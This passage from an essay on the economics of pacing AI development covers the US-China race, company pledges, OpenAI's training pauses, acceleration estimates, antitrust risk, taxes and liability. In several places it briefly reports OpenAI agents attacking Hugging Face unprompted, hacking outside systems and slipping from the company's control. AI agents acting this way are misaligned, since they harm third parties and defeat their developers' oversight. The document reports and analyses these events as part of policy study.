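The advantage also depends on American limits on chip exports, which may change. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes a choice between enforcing the limits firmly and trading them away in deals with China. In two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic expects Chinese companies to catch up quickly unless the United States tightens the limits, though Anthropic has an interest in tighter limits because it would benefit from weaker competitors. Wang thinks the gap in computing power is still widening, and that Chinese chips will need at least another decade to come close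 to the best American ones. But he notes that China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of electricity generation since 2020, about ten times as much as the United States, so a shortage of power would not hold it back if it got the chips.

Opponents of a slowdown think that any pause helps China. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank quoted by Roussel and colleagues, warned that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, which had announced plans to spend more than $53 billion on the way to superintelligence. In September 2026, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that the United States could not have a moratorium without losing its edge (Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*). Amodei, who wants companies to slow down, said the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was that China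 might not do the same.

These warnings apply most directly to a complete stop. Parrack proposes continuing research at a speed that preserves the US lead, or at least parity. He therefore concludes that the United States can slow down somewhat without China's agreement, and that how much depends on how fast China is really moving.

### What the winner gets

*Who'll win AI race?* (Sweet, 2026) interviews the Harvard economist Jason Furman, who doubts that the race has a finish line. He compares the best AI models to cars that can go 500 miles an hour. The extra speed matters to racing drivers, but most people would do just as well with a much slower car. He also expects the United States and China to keep learning from each other's discoveries. Search engines and social networks rewarded the biggest company because everyone wanted to be where everyone else was, but so far people can easily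 switch from one AI model to another.

If Furman is right, the loser keeps most of the benefits. Suppose that losing safely is worth 0.8 instead of 0 in Roussel and colleagues' model. Each of two equal states would then always prefer to pause if the other did. Each would pause even if the other raced, as long as a catastrophe was at least about as bad as a safe victory was good. When losing safely is worth 0, a catastrophe has to be nearly nine times as bad for a state to do this.

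Furman makes an exception for cybersecurity and military espionage, where he thinks the second-best model may not work at all. Governments care a great deal about these areas, so a state could agree with him about the economy and still race.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he finds Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which abilities China would lead in, how long the lead would last, and how a slightly better model would produce military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that China's plans emphasize using AI throughout the economy, in areas such as manufacturing and health care. That emphasis makes a single decisive finish to the race less likely,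 although China's military also wants AI.

### How a slowdown looks from China

Chinese commentators have treated American calls for a slowdown as another way to hold China back. Qi notes in the state-run *Global Times* that Amodei's proposal also asks for tighter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on Chinese companies that train their models on the outputs of American ones. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told Qi that a leader struggling to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down, and that no company will really slow down itself. Zhou Mi, a trade researcher, said that Americans assume other countries will do to them what they would do to others. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson criticized fear-mongering and confrontation and called for AI development that is open to all.

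These remarks show how a state newspaper presents the American debate, and they are weak evidence of how the Chinese government would respond if the United States offered a slowdown that China could verify. But they describe a real obstacle, because China has little reason to hold back if it believes the United States will keep racing in secret.

Chip controls that widen the United States' lead over China give it more room to slow down, but they could also make China less willing to slow down with it. In the calculations from Roussel and colleagues' model, as the leader's chance of winning rises from 50% to 88%, the level of *C* at which it would pause alone falls from 8.9 to 1.4. The level at which the laggard would join a pause rises from 1.6 to 3.6.

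## How companies and governments have set the pace in practice

In 2026 the leaders of rival AI companies said they wanted to slow down, and OpenAI twice stopped part of its own training. Under a social planner, every company would have kept to a chosen pace. In a race that nobody can leave, companies would go at full speed whatever their rivals offered. Companies willing to restrain themselves if others did would slow down once they saw their rivals slowing. Until then, they would have a reason to make their own pace easier for rivals to see.

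Most of what happened was talk, which is weaker evidence than action. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a company would slow down if its rivals did. Every company that would slow down says it would, but so do 60% of the others, because it sounds responsible. Hearing the statement should then raise the observer's estimate only to 62.5%. If every company that would slow down also makes a sacrifice that only 20% of the others would make, seeing that sacrifice should raise the estimate from 50% to 83%. These numbers are invented for illustration.

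### Offers to slow down together

In January, Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei of Anthropic both favoured a pause if every company joined, which suggests that their restraint depends on what others do. But Semafor reported that Amodei also wrote a 19,000-word essay arguing that democracies must move fast to outpace autocracies. He may have been willing to slow down alongside Google but not alongside China. A conditional offer is also easy to make for someone who doubts the condition will ever be met.

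In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed, as did Amodei. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

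John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Restraint in a trust dilemma depends on such shared expectations.

The statement is good evidence of the way many insiders see the race, but weaker evidence of what their companies would do, since most signatories don't set their company's pace. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", but OpenAI stopped some of its training the next month.

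Amodei went further in September, writing that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. He wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about how advanced AI might go wrong. He changed his mind because AI was speeding up the development of its own successors, and because a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that summer without being asked to.

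His plan has three steps, and Anthropic committed itself only to the first, giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Limits on speed would come later, through agreements first among companies in democratic countries and then among governments. A company that wanted to slow down only if its rivals did too would start this way, because evaluators would let the rivals check whether it had slowed down. A company that had no intention of slowing down might also start this way, because giving evaluators access has little effect on its speed.

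Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests that the company would behave differently under an agreement on pacing. The measurements cover how much AI research AI does itself, how well people oversee its work, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic said it would expect these numbers to shift if companies coordinated on pacing.

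Martin reports in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Amodei within 24 hours. Martin thinks the companies see themselves as in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI will slow down without some assurance about the other. AI stocks fell that week, so even talking about a slowdown may have hurt the companies.

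Agreement on the principle left the details unsettled. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Leicht observes that the industry had no standard for what counts as a slower pace. A slower pace could mean a limit on what models can do, on computing power, or on the share of resources that goes into new systems.

Self-interest could also explain the proposal. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. The company was ahead of OpenAI, had made a profit for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to go public. If everyone slows down together, the leader can keep its lead. Amodei's fears had also grown since January, so we can't tell from his change of mind whether those fears or his company's strong position mattered more.

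Self-interest explains OpenAI's support less well, since a slowdown might have kept it in second place. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, also said that safety concerns would delay its sale of shares. The delay looks like a sacrifice, although Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that OpenAI was meanwhile seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

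### When OpenAI stopped alone

On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards, as Axios (August 2026) reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...*. It stopped training and testing its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI (November 2026), in *Managing frontier AI risk*, says its frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds.

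These pauses are evidence against the idea that no company can ever slow down first, since OpenAI stopped without waiting for its rivals to promise anything. But the second pause lasted 11 days, or 3% of the shorter delay that Amodei had in mind, and a company can usually manage a stop for repairs. Another break-in could bring lawsuits and drive customers away, so OpenAI had reason to stop even if it cared only about itself. Barnett expected this kind of caution from developers who would suffer from their own mistakes.

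The pauses aren't examples of conditional restraint either, because OpenAI didn't offer them in exchange for anything. OpenAI also kept competing commercially. On September 29, while its most advanced training was still on hold, it launched new products, including a personal assistant.

That same day, Basu writes, *The New York Times* revealed that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The executives may have feared falling behind, but they may also have been overconfident or just wanted to ship products, as a monopolist would. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would have to compare how long companies test their models when a rival is close behind and when it is far behind. Release dates alone would not be enough, because two companies that use similar methods may finish at about the same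 time without either of them hurrying.

The pauses also bear on the assumption that Jones's planner can switch off AI everywhere. Someone inside a single company can order everything to stop, and at OpenAI someone did. Yet OpenAI struggled to contain its own agents, and Martin writes that it had effectively lost control of its technology in the attack on Hugging Face.

### How fast Anthropic has been moving

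The best public estimate of a leading company's speed comes from METR, which found that Anthropic is moving roughly twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. Lorica notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when it includes models from other companies.

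METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training does not explain the change. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and it saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Suppose a dangerous ability was two years away at the old pace. If progress is now twice as fast, the ability is one year away, and returning to the old pace would provide the extra year that Amodei wants. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, returning would add only about seven months. The case for returning to the old pace therefore depends heavily on the size of the speedup, which METR finds hard to estimate.

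A doubling of speed is consistent with a race but doesn't prove there is one, because a company with no rivals would also speed up if its tools improved this much. METR did its work between August and October, and most of the progress it measured came before Amodei's essay, so the estimate can't show whether Anthropic slowed down afterward. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models were still improving rapidly at the skills that matter for AI research. That doesn't show whether companies slowed down either, because they may have developed many of those models before September.

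Anthropic has also set itself a threshold, meant as an early warning, for how much AI speeds up its research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. A rival deciding whether to trust a company's promise to slow down would have to worry about this kind of disagreement, because a company that judges its own limits can be late to notice that it has reached them without breaking any promise.

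### Looking for a common measure of speed

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published data on how well 13 of the company's models predict text they have not seen. Researchers call the size of a model's errors on this task its pretraining loss, and a lower loss generally means a more capable model. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

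Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on this measure. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a certain milestone. On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own curve, saying he was "responding in kind", and offered to work on shared measures.

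Of the events of 2026, this exchange looks most like rivals restraining themselves if others do. One company revealed information that companies rarely share, and the other responded by revealing the same kind of information. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this kind of openness makes it easier for companies to keep to a slower pace. But publishing a curve does not commit a company to a limit, and a curve that shows rapid progress is also good publicity for a company that wants investors.

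A speed limit based on loss would be imperfect. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning after pretraining. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Companies could also use the wait to invent better training methods, then leap ahead when the limit rose.

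A company could also cheat on a limit on loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so its loss would make it look less advanced than it was. They still think the limit would be better than nothing, though worse than other proposals, and that it could form part of a broader system.

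Counting a developer's chips would not reliably show whether it is racing. Kaplan writes that most of the recent growth in capabilities has come from better algorithms, and that outsiders have typically overestimated how much computing power Anthropic used to train its models. A rival relying on such estimates could easily mistake a slowdown for a race, or miss a race driven by better algorithms.

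### The legal risk of agreeing

On September 18, 2026, AI chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, September 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). The leaders' quick public agreement might reassure a nervous rival, but it is also the basis for the lawsuit.

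The subscribers have a point in principle. If competing companies agree to improve their products more slowly, their customers may pay the same for less. Like an agreement to end a price war, a slowdown could bring the companies closer to their joint optimum without benefiting anyone else. Antitrust law has much more trouble with cases where competition itself endangers people who never bought the product.

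Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let companies discuss safety. Altman said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". Most of the antitrust specialists who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

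The legal risk makes it harder to tell what the companies want. If they have no binding agreement, each may prefer to race, or their lawyers may have told them not to sign one. Altman's remark suggests that legal risk can't fully explain what they do, since a company is free to slow down by itself. Pachocki's proposal might be easier to defend in court because each company would adopt the limits individually, but individual promises are also easier to drop. Leicht adds that some people say the president could use antitrust law to stop companies from coordinating.

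### A government that left the pace to the companies

The US government has more power than anyone else to act as a planner for American AI companies, but it chose to let them police themselves. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump called "morally binding". It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Basu sums up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, stay optimistic and self-regulate. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

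House Speaker Mike Johnson objected that the United States would lose its edge under a moratorium, which is consistent with a race between states. But a government that expects great benefits from AI might refuse to slow it down even without a foreign rival, and Trump vowed on the day of the accord not to "stifle" the technology. Public pressure could still change the politics. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a new movement called Team Human that demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

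Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sees the accord as progress because its recommendations are similar to Anthropic's promise of outside evaluators about two weeks earlier. He has long argued for a "Race to the Top", in which one company adopts a good practice and others copy it. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in them.

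If he is right, safety can help a company compete for staff, whereas in most race models it only slows the company down. The timing of the accord fits his account, but it also fits a simpler one, in which companies that had just suffered a run of embarrassing failures signed a voluntary pact hoping to avoid a law. In either case, a method of inspection spread from one company to the others, but a slower pace did not, because Anthropic had not promised one.

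In the same essay, Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. But he does want a law with speed limits, which would bind his competitors as well as Anthropic. A company would ask for such a law if it were willing to slow down but couldn't rely on its rivals to do the same, or if it expected the law to hurt its rivals more.

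### Talks between the United States and China

After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios (*U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026).

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said AI should stay "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. Voice of America reports that no written statement from the talks included that agreement (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, November 2026).

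The talks suggest that both governments see some shared danger, as rivals in a trust dilemma would. But rivals can talk about accidents while racing as hard as ever, and neither side has published a limit on how fast it will develop AI. A channel for incidents helps after something has gone wrong, but neither country can use it to learn how fast the other is moving, which each would need to know before slowing down.

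Singer thinks that the Chinese government's hostile reply to Amodei's September proposal probably reflects the current rivalry more than a settled position, and that the government may change its stance if Chinese companies start to find signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

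## Taxes, liability and limits derived from a planner's optimum

A social planner can choose a slower pace for AI, but a government has to order companies to slow down or give them a reason to. Economists usually turn first to a Pigouvian tax, which charges each company for the harm its choices do to other people.

### A tax on AI use

Suppose a company that uses *x* units of AI earns a profit of 10*x* − *x*²/2 and causes 4*x* of harm to outsiders. Another unit raises its profit by 10 − *x*, so it stops at 10 units. A planner would stop at 6 units, where another unit adds as much harm as profit. A tax of 4 per unit lowers the company's gain from another unit to 6 − *x*, so the company also stops at 6.

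Now suppose two such companies compete for a prize, and each unit that one adds takes 3 from the other. Another unit is worth 13 − *x* to the company that adds it, so without a tax each uses 13. The planner still wants each to use 6, because the 3 is only a transfer between the companies. A tax of 4 reduces each company's use to 9. Reducing it to 6 requires a tax of 7, which is 4 for the harm to outsiders and 3 for the gain taken from the rival.

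The rival's loss falls on someone else, so strictly speaking it belongs in any Pigouvian tax, but a regulator who set the tax by estimating accident damage would miss it. *Cognitive Debt* (2026), which studies people who let AI replace their own thinking, includes a similar term in its ideal tax, because each person who relies more on AI raises the standard that others have to meet.

In Gan's model of three racing labs, a tax on harm alone would leave much of the danger in place. At full speed, the risk of catastrophe is 75%. If each lab had to count all the harm its own speed does to the other two, the risk would fall to 33%. Removing the prize and leaving that harm uncounted would lower it to 12%. Holding the labs to the pace that is best for all three would take a tax of about 2.7% of everything a lab has at stake for each month it saves, and about 94% of the tax would go to offsetting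 the prize. (The tax is a new calculation from Gan's formulas, and it leaves out harm to anyone except the labs.)

A smaller tax may be enough if companies can watch each other. In the example from Fudenberg and Koh's model with a constant hazard of 0.3, pacing fails because each company expects 0.435 from a mutual race and only 0.400 from pacing together. Suppose the government taxes a company's profits whenever its technology is ahead of safety. A tax of just over 8% makes the mutual race worth less than pacing, and the threat of a race can then keep both companies pacing. If they couldn't react to each other, the tax would have to be above 28% to stop one from racing while the other paced.

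The government also needs something it can measure and tax. Faivre and Cen (2026) point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that utilities already measure the electricity and water that data centers use, but that separating AI from other computing is much harder. Virginia lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centers' electricity use. It comes close to a tax on AI use, but it would miss much of a race in which companies compete by improving their algorithms.

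Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would instead impose a one-time tax on large AI companies, paid in shares. A company would owe the same amount however fast it developed AI afterward, so the tax would spread the gains from AI without doing much to slow it. Tax bills do have a practical advantage, because they can pass the U.S. Senate with a simple majority, while other bills often need a supermajority.

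### When some industries should wait longer

A single tax rate also ignores differences between uses of AI. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) works out what a planner and companies would each do when AI is more dangerous in some industries than in others.

In the model, each industry can switch from an old technology to AI, which improves faster. Nobody knows at first whether AI will turn out to have disastrous uses. If a disaster happens, some of the industries that have adopted AI can't switch back, and they keep doing harm. The harm grows as AI becomes more capable.

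Waiting is useful because people learn from the absence of a disaster. In the paper's illustration, the chance that AI has such a flaw starts at 20%, and the flaw would take 20 years on average to cause a disaster. If nothing has happened after 20 years, the chance falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

The planner lets an industry adopt AI once the extra output from using it for another year exceeds

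(chance of disaster that year) × (chance of being unable to go back) × (value of everything lost afterward).

The industries that could do the least harm therefore adopt AI first. A company makes the same comparison but counts only the harm it would bear itself. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with companies that bear the square root of the full harm, so if the harm is worth five times an industry's output, its companies bear only 2.2 times that output. The table gives the year in which an industry would adopt AI, newly calculated from their formulas, assuming the old technology improves by 2% a year.

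| Harm after a disaster, as a multiple of the industry's output | Planner, AI improves 2.6% a year | Companies, 2.6% | Planner, 3.8% | Companies, 3.8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 18 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 35 | 27 | 48 | 33 |
| 5 | 43 | 31 | 59 | 40 |

Faster progress leads to earlier adoption in the safest industries but later adoption in the others. The potential harm grows with AI's abilities, and when most of the benefits lie far in the future, waiting a few years gives up little of their value.

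A tax can correct the companies' timing if it equals the expected harm they leave out of their decisions. For an industry in the bottom row, with AI improving at 2.6% a year, the tax would start at 99% of the industry's output and fall to 14% by year 43, when its companies would adopt AI. It falls because people become less worried about a disaster.

The regulator would need a separate tax for each industry, which requires detailed knowledge of the harms. A uniform tax could delay adoption but couldn't change which industry goes first. Suppose that, after a disaster, AI in social media would do harm worth five times the industry's output, and the platforms would bear harm worth only one times output. In medicine, the harm would be twice the industry's output, and companies would bear 1.5 times output. With AI improving at 2.6% a year, social media would adopt it in year 18 and medicine in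 year 24. The planner would want medicine to start in year 29 and social media in year 43. Banning AI in social media until year 43 would let medicine go first.

Acemoglu and Lensman show that some limit of this kind always improves on an unregulated market in which companies bear less than the full harm. Combining the limit with a uniform tax works better still. They see this as some support for the European Union's stricter rules on high-risk uses, but add that regulators should revise the rules as they learn.

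The model is poorly suited to studying extinction because it assumes that industries that haven't adopted AI carry on safely after a disaster. It also gives each industry only one company, so companies don't race each other for a prize. Finally, it assumes that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses AI. If they learned mainly by using it, trying it early in a few industries could be worth the risk.

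### When regulators can't see what developers believe

AI developers may sincerely believe their products are safer than the government thinks they are. *Regulating artificial intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) finds that this disagreement undermines Pigouvian taxes.

The model in the March 2025 version of the paper has one developer, who can release a product to everyone or test it first on a limited number of people. After the test, the developer can release the product widely or withdraw it. Because the developer is only one of the many people its product might harm, it releases products that a planner would hold back.

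Suppose a product is worth 10 to its users. Society expects it to cause 15 in harm to everyone else, but the developer expects only 5. If the government charges for the harm after it happens, the developer expects a bill of 5 and releases the product. If the government instead charges 15 in advance, based on its own estimate, the developer doesn't release it.

Charging in advance doesn't solve the problem of how many people to include in the test. An optimistic developer expects good news, so it values testing more and is willing to expose more people to the product. In one version of the model, the size of the test rises with the square of the value the developer puts on the results. A developer that values them 50% more than society does would then test on 2.25 times as many people as society would choose.

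The government could correct for this by taxing optimistic developers more, but it can't observe what they believe. If it asked, they would have a reason to understate their optimism to lower their tax. A single tax rate would have to be set for the average developer, so some tests would be too big and others too small.

Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose a rule with two stages:

1. The regulator either lets the developer release the product at once or requires a test, with a limit on the number of people in it.
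2. After the test, the regulator approves the product or orders the developer to withdraw it.

In the model, the limit achieves the planner's result without the regulator knowing what any developer believes. Every developer is at least as optimistic as society, so each wants to test on at least as many people as the limit allows, and all of them test on exactly that many. A tax could do the same only if it took all the revenue of any developer who broke the limit, which would in effect make it a limit.

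Financial regulators already do something similar. In 2015, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority began letting companies test new financial products on limited groups of customers, and more than 50 other financial regulators have since followed.

The result assumes that society's estimate of the danger is the right one to use. If the developer's estimate is right instead, the rule holds back a good product. The result also assumes that the test is much safer than full release. That is reasonable for a chatbot that might give bad advice, but if the main danger comes from building a very capable system, limiting the number of users does little to reduce it.

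### Liability

Liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens, so the regulator doesn't have to predict the harm, and a careful company that causes no accidents pays nothing. The economist Joshua Gans finds that in many situations liability works better than restrictions set in advance.

Liability also has an advantage in a race, because a fine that only the guilty company pays would make going first less attractive, unlike the shared catastrophe in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*.

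But liability can't make a company pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can lose at most $1 trillion, so it expects to pay only $10 billion. Guerreiro and colleagues consider a company that can't owe more than its sales revenue. They find that charging it for actual harm no longer leads it to the planner's choice, even if everyone agrees about the danger, but that their two-stage rule still works.

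Liability could not be enforced after human extinction, because no courts, victims or companies would remain. Charging companies for the risk in advance avoids this problem. But at $10 million a life, a 1% chance of killing all of the roughly 340 million Americans is an expected loss of $34 trillion, more than a year of US GDP. No company could pay that, so the charge would amount to a ban.

Liability could still reduce the risk of extinction if the same carelessness also causes smaller accidents. Suppose 99 out of 100 careless releases cause $1 billion of damage each, and the other causes a $1 trillion catastrophe that nobody could pay for. The average damage is about $11 billion, so courts would have to charge about 11 times the actual damage for each smaller accident to make companies account for the whole risk. Somebody would have to estimate how often the same carelessness would cause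 a catastrophe. This approach also fails if the first serious accident causes extinction, because courts would have had no smaller accidents to penalize.

Choi and colleagues treat liability as the first of two steps. It should align the companies' joint interest with society's, using the same formula as for a company with no rival. The second step aligns each company's own interest with the joint one by making it less valuable to be first and making the companies' technologies less alike.

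The earlier example of a race to the bottom shows why both steps matter. There was a 57% chance that the technology was unsafe, and the first company to release it kept 80% of the market. Liability was 100, which is the right level if the harm is 200 and consumers gain as much as the companies earn. Even so, both companies released the technology immediately when both should have tested it.

Reducing the first company's market share would change this. Below about 70%, each company would test if it expected the other to test. Below about 66%, each would test regardless of what the other did. A government could try to lower the share by making it easier for customers to take their data and settings to a competitor. But Choi and colleagues doubt that governments have many ways to reduce a first mover's advantage, especially when fear of missing out also drives the race. They think direct rules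 based on a product's risk, such as those in the European Union's AI Act, may be necessary.

### Why half a remedy can backfire

In 1956, the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that fixing one problem in a market can make things worse if other problems remain. An efficient outcome has to meet several conditions at once. If one can't be met, the best available outcome, called the second best, usually violates some of the others too.

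A standard example is a factory that pollutes a river and has no competitors. It already keeps its prices high by producing less than it should. A tax equal to the full harm from the pollution could reduce its output so much that people end up worse off than with no tax.

Choi and colleagues' race is a similar case. If the government can't reduce the first company's 80% share of the market, a liability slightly above 121 gets both companies to test, whereas the supposedly correct level of 100 does not. The higher liability would make a company with no rival too cautious.

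Safety requirements can also speed up the race when nobody limits speed. If a rule made the labs in Gan's model put 25% of their computing power into safety instead of 5%, they would raise their capability research from 50% to 75% and leave nothing for customers. The risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, less than it would have fallen without the faster race. Gan expects the same weakness in the White House accord, because it calls for safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

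A planner might slow AI by limiting access to chips and spend the resources it saved on safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that limiting resources can increase the risk of doom when there are few companies, because the companies still decide how to divide what they have left. The table shows the effect of a limit that halves every company's resources in the invented model used earlier.

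| Companies | Risk of doom without the limit | Risk with the limit | Years until AGI without the limit | Years with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.7% | 16.7% | 12 | 20 |
| 2 | 21.9% | 22.7% | 8 | 15 |
| 6 | 28.1% | 27.4% | 6 | 12 |

One or two companies want AGI soon, so they respond to the limit by putting a larger share of their resources into speed. The model leaves out any benefit from the extra years before AGI arrives. That benefit could matter more than these changes in risk if outside researchers used the time to make AI safer.

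Mergers reduce the risk more, from 28.1% to 21.9% if six companies became two with the same total resources. In the UChicago Harris article, Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then giving those that remain more support. In the invented model, extra support would reduce the risk slightly further after the mergers, but would raise it if all six companies remained. However, a merged company can charge its customers more, and it still has little reason to take harm to outsiders into account.

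Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious public project can help, both by offering a safer route to AGI and by encouraging private companies to be more careful. In the invented model, the second effect depends on whether the project replaces a company or joins the race as an extra competitor. If a public project takes over one of three companies and spends only 10% of its resources on speed, the other two reduce their share from 25% to 23%, and the overall risk falls from 25% to 21%. If an equally large project instead joins two existing companies, they increase their share from 22% to 23%. The overall risk still falls slightly, from 22% to 21%, because the more cautious project might win.

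Gan finds that complete openness could replace both a tax on harm and a tax on the prize. If every lab published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead. Each lab's research would also make every lab's AI more dangerous, so slowing down would protect a lab much more than it would without openness. The labs would slow to the pace that is best for them jointly. In practice, labs would publish late and keep some discoveries to themselves, and foreign competitors could use whatever they published.

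### When development can move abroad

Leakage is the part of an activity that moves abroad when a country restricts it at home. Faivre and Cen warn that taxes on electricity or water could lead AI companies to look for the places with the lowest taxes. If a rule removes 100 units of dangerous work at home and 50 reappear abroad, danger falls by only half as much worldwide as it does at home. If the work is also twice as dangerous abroad, worldwide danger does not fall at all.

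Leakage also weakens a government's reasons for charging the full tax. In the example at the start of this section, the right tax was 7 when two companies competed for a prize. Suppose the companies are in different countries, and half of the outsiders live in each. Each government counts only the harm to its own citizens, which is 2 per unit. If half of any work its company gives up reappears abroad, each unit given up prevents only 1 of harm. The prize of 3 now comes from a foreign company, so the government counts it as a national gain and doesn't want to tax it. Each government therefore sets a tax of 1, and each company uses 12 units of AI, while a planner for both countries would want 6.

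How much work moves abroad depends on what the rule restricts. A company that moves its research to another country needs chips there, and the United States has most of the world's computing power. That makes it harder for American companies to leave, but it doesn't stop foreign companies from expanding. A tax on AI services sold within a country is harder to escape, because it applies wherever the data center is. But it doesn't cover models a company builds for its own research.

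Limits on particular uses, like those that Acemoglu and Lensman propose, should push the least activity abroad, because a hospital or a school can't relocate to avoid a rule about how it uses AI. But these limits do little to prevent harm from a foreign lab that loses control of a dangerous system. Guerreiro and colleagues, whose model covers a single country, conclude that harms that cross borders require international cooperation. They add that testing and approving AI worldwide would take a large public investment in computing power and expertise.

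## What a planner's optimum is good for when nobody can carry it out

A government can tax or limit only the AI companies within its reach, so nobody can put a planner's optimum into effect for the whole world. People could still use the optimum to measure how much worse off a race leaves people, set a target for an agreement, work out who would need compensation, or reject a policy.

### Measuring what a race costs

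In Currie's race with log utility and a lead of 1.8 units, even the winner ended up worse off than with no AI, at 4.9 instead of 6. The planner reached 6.7, so competition turned a possible gain of 0.7 into a loss of 1.1. Without the planner's result, a reader could conclude that AI is simply a bad technology.

That loss is about as bad as permanently giving up two-thirds of today's consumption. If the curvature *γ* is 2 instead of 1, the same calculation gives only about 8%. The race is worse than having no AI in both cases, but the size of the loss means little unless we know the value of *γ*.

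The benchmark and the race model also need to share the same assumptions about growth, danger and whose welfare counts. Jones's planner accepts some risk, while the ideal risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model is zero. Subtracting one paper's result from the other's would partly measure the difference in their assumptions.

### Setting a target for a treaty or standard

In the earlier example of a tax on AI use, two untaxed companies competing for a prize each use 13 units of AI, while a planner would have each use 6. Each company earns 45.5 in the race but would earn only 42 at the planner's level, so the threat of going back to racing couldn't keep them at that level.

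They would both prefer any shared limit between 7 and 13 units to the race, but each would be tempted to cheat. Suppose they choose their AI use once a year, see each other's choices, and race forever if either cheats. The strictest limit that can last then depends on how much they care about the future.

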